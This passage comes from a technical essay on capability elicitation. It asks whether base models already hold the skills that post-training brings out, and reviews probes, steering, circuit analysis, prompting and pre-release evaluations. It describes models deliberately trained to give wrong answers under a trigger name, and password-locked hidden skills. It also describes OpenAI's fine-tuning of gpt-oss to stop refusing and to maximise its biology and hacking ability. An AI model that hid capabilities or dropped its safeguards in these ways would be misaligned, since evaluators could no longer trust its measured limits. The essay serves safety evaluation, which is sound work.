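These controls make the ceiling claim testable. If the post-trained model scores *d* on a task, a stated kind of probe, trained on at most *n* examples, must read the answers to new problems from the base model's activations with accuracy *d*. The same probe must fail on both a random network and the raw input. The claim is refuted if the base model fails this test on even one task where the post-trained model scores *d*.

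This version works better for facts than for long reasoning. A model that needs 5,000 tokens to solve a problem hasn't computed the answer by the time it finishes reading the question. A probe of its activations at that point would therefore fail, even if the model could solve the problem by writing out the steps.

### Quirky models

A probe trained without labels can't learn the task from them. Burns and others proposed such a method in 2022, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

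(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe for truth would satisfy both terms, but so would a probe for any other consistent set of opinions, such as an astrologer's. The method also doesn't determine which of its two answers means "true", so researchers use labelled examples to decide. Roger found in 2023 that some probes with random weights scored well after this step alone.

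In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared CCS with supervised probes on models trained to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters separately on each of 12 datasets. The models learnt to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". In the addition task, a model given a "Bob" prompt labels a sum true if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 347 + 286 = 733 true and 347 + 286 = 633 false.

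Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when they trained it only on easy Alice questions and tested it on hard Bob questions. The 75% recovery raised the average AUROC from 0.53 to about 0.79, with a ceiling of 0.87.

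In this harder test, CCS recovered 54% when trained on easy Alice questions, but only 15% when trained, as its inventors intended, on all the prompts together. Consistency evidently isn't enough to identify the truth when the model has also learnt another set of answers.

As with the password-locked models, the researchers knew that the skill was present, so the experiment tests the probes. The supervised ones did well, but on addition they may be reading an intermediate step, because a model has to work out the correct sum to apply the Bob rule. In a task on whether one sentence implies another, however, the Bob rule depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation word. The best method recovered 86% on that task and 81% on addition, so intermediate steps can't explain everything. The results provide little evidence about pretraining, because fine-tuning had just trained the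 models on correct answers.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge in models that nobody had trained to give wrong answers. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers, B the set of plausible wrong ones, and S a function that scores answers using the model. Then

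K = the share of pairs (a, b), with a in A and b in B, for which S(q, a) > S(q, b).

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of the answer, or of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score.

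One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The example lists two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of the answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" did so in five, and a linear probe did so in all eight.

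In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They had trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the tested facts from its training labels. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap in K was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

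On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Post-training that made the model give these answers would refute the ceiling claim if the ceiling is defined by 1,000 samples, but not if it is defined by probes.

The 40% gap is between one probe and three external scores, but the definition compares the probe with every possible external score. A better prompt for checking answers could therefore make some of this hidden knowledge external. Llama's gap was small mainly because the model did well when prompted to judge whether an answer was true.

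The probe may also be detecting whether an answer names a real person or company, rather than whether it is correct. The added answers all do, while some of the sampled ones may be garbled or invented. A probe that scores real record labels above invented ones would often rank the right label first without connecting it to the song. One could test this by also adding answers that are correct for other questions of the same type. If the probe ranks those just as high, it isn't detecting which answer is correct for this question.

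### Why recognising an answer is weaker than producing it

A model has to find an answer among everything it might say, whereas a probe in this study chooses from a list that contains the answer. Suppose K is 0.999, meaning that a score puts the correct answer above any given wrong one 99.9% of the time, independently for each. With 200 wrong answers on the list, the correct one comes first 82% of the time. With the same K, if the question is who someone married and the candidates are all 8.2 billion people alive, about 8 million of them rank above the correct one.

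In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose from a list of 1,000 sampled answers, and to 32.0% when the researchers also put the correct answer on the list. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the correct answer, which required already knowing it.

Recognising a correct answer is more useful when a program can list the candidates, as in the earlier example where a program tries every possible product for a three-digit multiplication. In practice, no program can list the candidates for a long proof, so a model that recognises a correct proof may be no closer to writing one.

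### Interventions that work before prompts do

A probe shows what a researcher can read from the activations, but the model may never use that information. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations and observes the effect on the output. Steering is an intervention that adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. If steering makes the model succeed, the model's later layers can use the changed activations.

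Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used interventions to find when image-generation models learned a skill. They trained small models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With ordinary prompts, some of five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and the others failed. When the researchers strengthened the components for "blue" and "small" inside the model, all five succeeded after about 6,000 steps. Prompting for a more intense blue worked at about the same point in training.

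Before that point, none of these methods worked. The earlier checkpoints had the same design and nearly the same training, so they serve as negative controls showing that the intervention doesn't create the skill by itself. In a test with photographs of faces, ordinary prompts didn't produce women with hats at any point within 2 million steps, but interventions began to work after about 500,000. These are image models, and the task is to combine two visible features, so mathematical reasoning in language models may not develop in the same way.

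### Steering base models to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered base models with help from their post-trained versions. They automatically sorted the sentences in a post-trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the token the post-trained model would write next.

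They then ran both models together. If both models ranked the same next token highest, the program wrote it. Otherwise, the program used the trained model's activations to select a category, added that category's vector to the base model's activations, and let the base model choose the token. The table shows some of the results on MATH-500.

| Base model | Later training | Base alone | Steered | Trained model |
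|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Steering recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from distillation, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, whereas distillation adds new reasoning.

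The two rows for Qwen2.5-32B weaken the conclusion about distillation. Both rows use the same base model, so its capability under this method is at least the better of the two steered scores, 81.8%. Using that score, steering recovers about 57% of the distilled model's gain on MATH-500, not 15%. The distilled model may still reason differently internally, but its score is weaker evidence of new skills than the 15% figure suggests. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their way of training the vectors may work poorly for distilled models.

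Steering with random directions of the same size made the base models worse, and choosing categories at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. These controls show that the trained vectors matter, but not whether they drew out reasoning the base models already had or taught it to them. The 15 vectors for Qwen2.5-32B contain 76,800 numbers, or more than a million bits, while 13 numbers were enough to change a model's score in the TinyLoRA experiments. The missing control is to train such vectors for a base model known to lack the skill.

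The trained model also helps throughout the answer. By a simple count, its steering could carry enough information to give correct answers by itself, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors applied to 5% to 12% of tokens can't. In a 500-token answer with 6% of its tokens steered, the choice of positions and categories can convey up to about 280 bits, far more than a short numerical answer needs. The system probably doesn't use this capacity to spell out answers, but the trained model does signal where the base model is about to go wrong, as in the hybrid that swapped tokens.

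### The Master Key proposal

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a capability as latent if steering or prompting can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Their Master Key Hypothesis is that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and that a linear map can transfer this direction to another model.

The direction is found by subtracting a model's activations without the behaviour from its activations with it. The two sets of activations can come from two prompts, or from a base model and its post-trained version. The direction is then translated into the activations of a target model and added at every layer, without gradient training.

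Gemma-2-9B solved 3.0% of GSM8K problems when the prompt asked for only a final answer. Steering it with a step-by-step direction from the 2-billion-parameter version raised this to 60.1%, and a step-by-step prompt raised it to 66.6%. Steering the smaller model with a direction from the larger one raised its score only from 5.8% to 9.5%, and the prompt raised it to 13.3%. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that steering can't introduce a capability that a model lacks. The agreement between steering and prompting supports this inference, but the failure of one direction doesn't show that others would fail.

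They also report that steering can do better than post-training. A direction from Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on a set of mathematics problems from 61.1% to 71.3%, while the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.8%. However, the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on the same problems. Something in the setup probably lowered the larger post-trained model's score, which makes that score a poor baseline.

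Steering and training overlap, because adding a fixed vector at some layer has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, which is a model parameter. Venhoff and colleagues used gradient training to obtain their vectors, so it is unclear whether a skill the model shows with them should count as latent or absent. A vector chosen separately for each question could also contain the answer, just as a tailored prompt can. The definition therefore has to specify how the evaluator may obtain the vector, how many numbers it may contain, and how many questions it must work for. Balasubramanian and colleagues call their own definitions incomplete.

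Once those limits are fixed, the method can show either that a model has a skill or that it lacks it. Under Venhoff and colleagues' method, Qwen2.5-32B has the skill tested by MATH-500 if *d* is 80%, but not if *d* is 90%. Its RL-trained version scores above 90%.

### Attention heads that appear after post-training

New internal mechanisms after post-training might seem to show that a model has gained a new skill. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report evidence of such mechanisms in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They automatically identified each model's circuit for a task, meaning the components and connections that most affect its output. They call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the post-trained model's circuit but not to the starting model's.

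Distillation and supervised fine-tuning produced many emergent attention heads. In a fine-tuning run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the new heads lasted until the end of training. GRPO produced fewer in the same model, and they came and went as the reward fluctuated. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mostly optimises pathways that already exist.

Both models have the same heads, including those called emergent. Because the method keeps only the highest-scoring connections, a small change in importance can move a head into the circuit. The researchers also traced each model's circuit using text in that model's own style of answer, so some of the differences between the circuits' heads may come from the text.

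One experiment tested whether the emergent heads matter by switching off 5 to 10 of them in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 30.0 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 16.6 | 66.2 → 59.0 | 18.6 → 17.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 40.0 → 53.3 | 43.3 → 46.6 | 81.9 → 78.3 | 35.3 → 35.8 |

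The smaller model got worse on all four tests, but the larger one improved on three. Two of the four changes on AIME amount to a single problem each. Switching off about ten emergent heads in the fine-tuned models often brought scores close to zero. Those models therefore depended on the heads, but the starting model may have too.

Ablation can also miss a component's role if other components do the same job. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly states in its subtitle that removing a single direction from the activations "is not a necessity test".

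Even if a mechanism is certainly new, it may not give the model a new skill. For example, a model might multiply by adding partial products before post-training and by another method afterwards, but get the same score on every problem. A user couldn't do anything new with it. Conversely, training can raise a score from 4% to 90% by making an existing mechanism more reliable, without adding a component.

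If a skill is defined by its circuit, a new circuit refutes the ceiling claim, but showing that the circuit is new requires evidence that the base model didn't have it, even in an inactive form. Strengthening the relevant heads in the base model is a more direct test than comparing the two models' circuit diagrams. Park, Jeong and Kang took heads that had emerged early in GRPO training and multiplied their activations in the base model by 1.3. The base model's MATH score rose from 56% to 60%, while its AIME 2024 and AMC scores fell. The heads could therefore already help with one kind of problem, although they had not been part of the base model's measured circuit.

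## What released models were later found able to do

An evaluator can use only the prompts, samplers and training methods that exist at the time of the test. A model that fails may later pass with a better method, even though the released weights haven't changed. This has happened with several released models, so a finding that a capability is absent needs to include the date and the methods tried.

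### Step-by-step prompts

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues tried few-shot prompts whose examples showed the intermediate steps as well as the answers (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on the GSM8K word problems, beating a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that used a verifier.

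Four months later, Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only the words "Let's think step by step". *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) then reported an automatic search for better wording, which found a longer sentence telling the model to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". The table shows how text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, performed with these prompts. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems.

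| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| "Let's think step by step" (May 2022) | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Wording found by search (November 2022) | 82.0% | 43.0% |

Suppose the threshold *d* is 40% on GSM8K, and the evaluator allows one answer per problem and no worked examples. The model scores almost 30 points below *d* when given only the question, but passes when Kojima's phrase "Let's think step by step" is added. The phrase contains no arithmetic, so the skill it brought out must have been in the weights already.

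The model had been post-trained, so its scores alone are weak evidence of what pretraining supplied. But Kojima et al. found gains of similar size with PaLM, which had no instruction tuning. The prompt also makes the model write much more before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from extra computation. Even with the prompt, an evaluator who capped answers at a few tokens would have found the skill absent.

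### Measuring gains in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They called these post-training enhancements, a term that covers prompts, tools and programs built around a model as well as further training. Ten points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten points on another, so they converted every gain into the extra pretraining compute that would have produced it.

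Let s(C) be the score of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, and s⁺(C) the score of the same model with the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

C′ / C, where s(C′) = s⁺(C).

A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and a fine-tuned verifier chose one of them. This beat a fine-tuned version with 175 billion parameters that answered directly, so the method improved performance more than training with about 26 times as much compute did.

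When no such pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain from a trend. On one mathematics test, using about 200 times more compute raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training the verifier raised it by 8 points. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5. An evaluator who doesn't know about one of these underestimates what users will eventually get out of the model, much as if they had tested a model trained with a fifth of the compute. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. The table lists running costs as multiples of the cost of ordinary use.

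| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | > 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 | A prompt |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | > 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 | Marks for practice solutions |
| Toolformer | > 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 | Calculator, search engine and other tools |
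| Imitating a larger model | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 | The larger model's explanations |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | > 67 on mathematics, about 5 on other science tests | 10% | 1 | 118 gigabytes of papers |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose papers they drew on had reason to choose benchmarks on which their own techniques did well. A large gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on a benchmark. Davidson and colleagues' trend method gave a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test for the scientific text combined with majority voting. They say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

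For the ceiling claim, the last column matters more than the size of the gain. A step-by-step prompt adds almost nothing, so its gain is good evidence of elicitation. But 118 gigabytes of papers could teach a model a lot of mathematics. If our small base model gets a calculator and then multiplies correctly every time, it has learnt when to use the calculator, which does the multiplying. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't distinguish these cases, so a large gain doesn't show that the model already had the skill.

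### More recent models

The clearest recent case among open-weight models is Olmo-3-7B. As described earlier, two fixed opening tokens raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%. *Thomson* (2026) reports a smaller gain for a much larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B. A test-time method called Fusion, which used four times the usual decoding compute, raised the model's average over four families of tests by 6.1 points, to 71.2. *Thomson* uses "base model" to mean the model as released, before the project's further training. The further-trained version scored 71.9 in a single pass, with about a quarter of the compute per query that Fusion used.

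If *d* is 71.9, the released model falls 0.7 points short under Fusion. Such a small gap is weak evidence that the further training added a skill, especially since an evaluator could use more than one test-time method or more than four times the compute.

Gains can be much larger when other models write the software around the model being tested. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote this software for GPT-5.4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that averaged 48.8% without help. All 11 configurations of builder models improved the average. With the best program, GPT-5.4-mini beat the unaided GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that a builder's reasoning can become part of the program. If so, some of the skill comes from the builder, and the result is closer to the calculator example than to Kojima's prompt.

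METR (2024), which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measured how much successive improvements raised GPT-4's success rate on 195 computer, research and reasoning tasks. Unusually, it had access to the base model, which succeeded 5% of the time when given simple tools and a demonstration in the prompt. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30% with the same tools. METR then added better tools and a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. This brought the score to 38%, but the increase from 30% wasn't statistically significant.

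At *d* = 30%, the GPT-4 base model therefore lacked the skill under METR's method. But METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and never gave it the better tools, so the comparison is weak evidence against the ceiling claim. The small last step is more informative about released models, because it took considerable effort and METR had expected such effort to matter.

The published record shows that later methods can reveal capabilities a model was judged to lack, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens, because researchers publish a prompt that adds 60 points and rarely report the ones that add nothing.

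### METR's elicitation guidelines

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know what other people could make it do. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for measuring the capabilities that are likely to be accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", which defines capability by access method and budget.

The evaluator starts by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, then runs it on a set of practice tasks and sorts its failures:

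- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix on one kind of task that may do harm on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, for instance.

On the final test, the evaluator repairs spurious failures or counts them as successes, and counts real failures as failures. The evaluator can either repair tradeoff failures on the final test or try to fix them beforehand on the practice tasks. This lets the evaluator estimate what moderate effort would achieve without doing all the work.

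Here, *T* is a set of tasks that a model carries out with tools, and *A* includes fine-tuning, prompting and repairs. *B* is a moderate amount of effort, to which the evaluator adds a safety margin. The assumed actor could be someone who fine-tunes stolen or published weights, an employee of the developer, or one of many users trying different prompts.

Whether a failure has "no obvious fix" depends on what the evaluator knows as well as on the model. In 2021, a model's failure on word problems would have counted as real. By the middle of 2022, the same failure would have counted as largely spurious, because adding five words to the prompt fixed much of it. METR describes its categories as informed guesses and suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether it misses a hidden skill.

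METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to improve it that much. This makes the verdict on a model a prediction, made on a known date, that others can check.

### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker can collect specialised data but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

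The researchers started from a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They then used more reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they trained it on specialised questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 hacking exercises, each of which involves breaking into a system to find a hidden string. They kept a set of professional-level exercises for the final test.

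The training raised several biology scores substantially. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, so prompting alone would have revealed no capability. The fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four in-house biology tests and lower on the other three. On external tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

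In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Scores on the professional exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model succeeded in simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing the best of several attempts, but none added more than four points. They fitted a curve to the model's pass@k and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Whether the model has the capability in practice therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. An attacker can make hundreds when searching open-source code for weaknesses, but not when trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

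Most of the remaining failures in cybersecurity came from general mistakes, such as giving up too soon, wasting time on slow commands, and mishandling tools. METR's guidelines list giving up with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, so an evaluator who followed them might have fixed the cause of some of these failures and reported a higher capability for the same model.

The stated threshold was OpenAI's "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues could use o3's scores as a reference for *d*. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what its release would add. They concluded that the release might add a little in biology but wouldn't significantly advance what was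 possible. They didn't fine-tune those three models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous.

The scores are lower bounds, despite the words "worst-case" in the title. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data or more elaborate tools could have raised them. They also mention that an attacker could train the model on biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. This would teach the model new knowledge rather than elicit what it already had, and results from the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that it can be slow.

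### Assessments of later open models

Other developers use a similar definition. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safety training, so the developer assumed an actor able to customise them and fine-tuned variants of both models. Outside organisations tested for dangerous knowledge, cyber capabilities and attempts to escape control. The standard for capabilities was whether the models would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models make possible, and the testers found nothing that would.

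*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before such a release, because ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. Its list of changes that users might make to the weights also includes steering, pruning (removing parts of the network) and merging with other models. No evaluator can try every combination of these, so even a thorough one has to choose *A*.

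### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

The best score a developer finds before release is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as is the best score from any set of prompts and decoders, and it reflects the methods tried by then. A ceiling in the strict sense would also limit what all later methods can reach, and no test can establish that.

This matters most for models with open weights. A developer can block a dangerous prompt on a hosted model or withdraw the model, but can do neither once people have copied the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that open weights let more actors augment a model's capabilities for malicious purposes without oversight, though many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the model's safeguards.

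Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a score below the dangerous one. They cite a rule Anthropic adopted in 2023 that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. But past gains vary too widely to help much in choosing the size of the buffer. Ten points would have covered METR's improvements to the released GPT-4, but not the 61 points that Kojima's prompt added on MultiArith.

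One reply is that people deciding whether to release a model only need to know that a specified kind of attacker, with a specified budget, probably can't reach a dangerous score while the model is still useful for an attack. They don't need a permanent limit, because the same attacker may have access to better models in a few years anyway. Another team can also try to refute such a claim by using the published weights and the same budget to get a higher score.

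The budget also needs a date, because more people can afford the same training run as computing gets cheaper. Comparing a model with already-public models avoids part of this problem, because cheaper computing and better methods will usually help the older models too. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level.

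For a release decision, the evaluator also needs a broader *A* than for the ceiling claim. An attacker doesn't care whether a working exploit came from the model's weights, a search engine or 10,000 new training examples, so the evaluator should allow all of them. For the ceiling claim, the evaluator has to exclude tools and data that could supply the skill. Suppose that in 2027 someone finds a short, general prompt with which the unmodified gpt-oss matches o3 at hacking. OpenAI's finding that its own methods fell short in 2025 would still be true, but any forecast based on it would have failed, and the released weights would have contained the skill all along. If a new hacking tool produced the same improvement, the forecast would also have failed, but nobody could conclude that the model had the skill in 2025.
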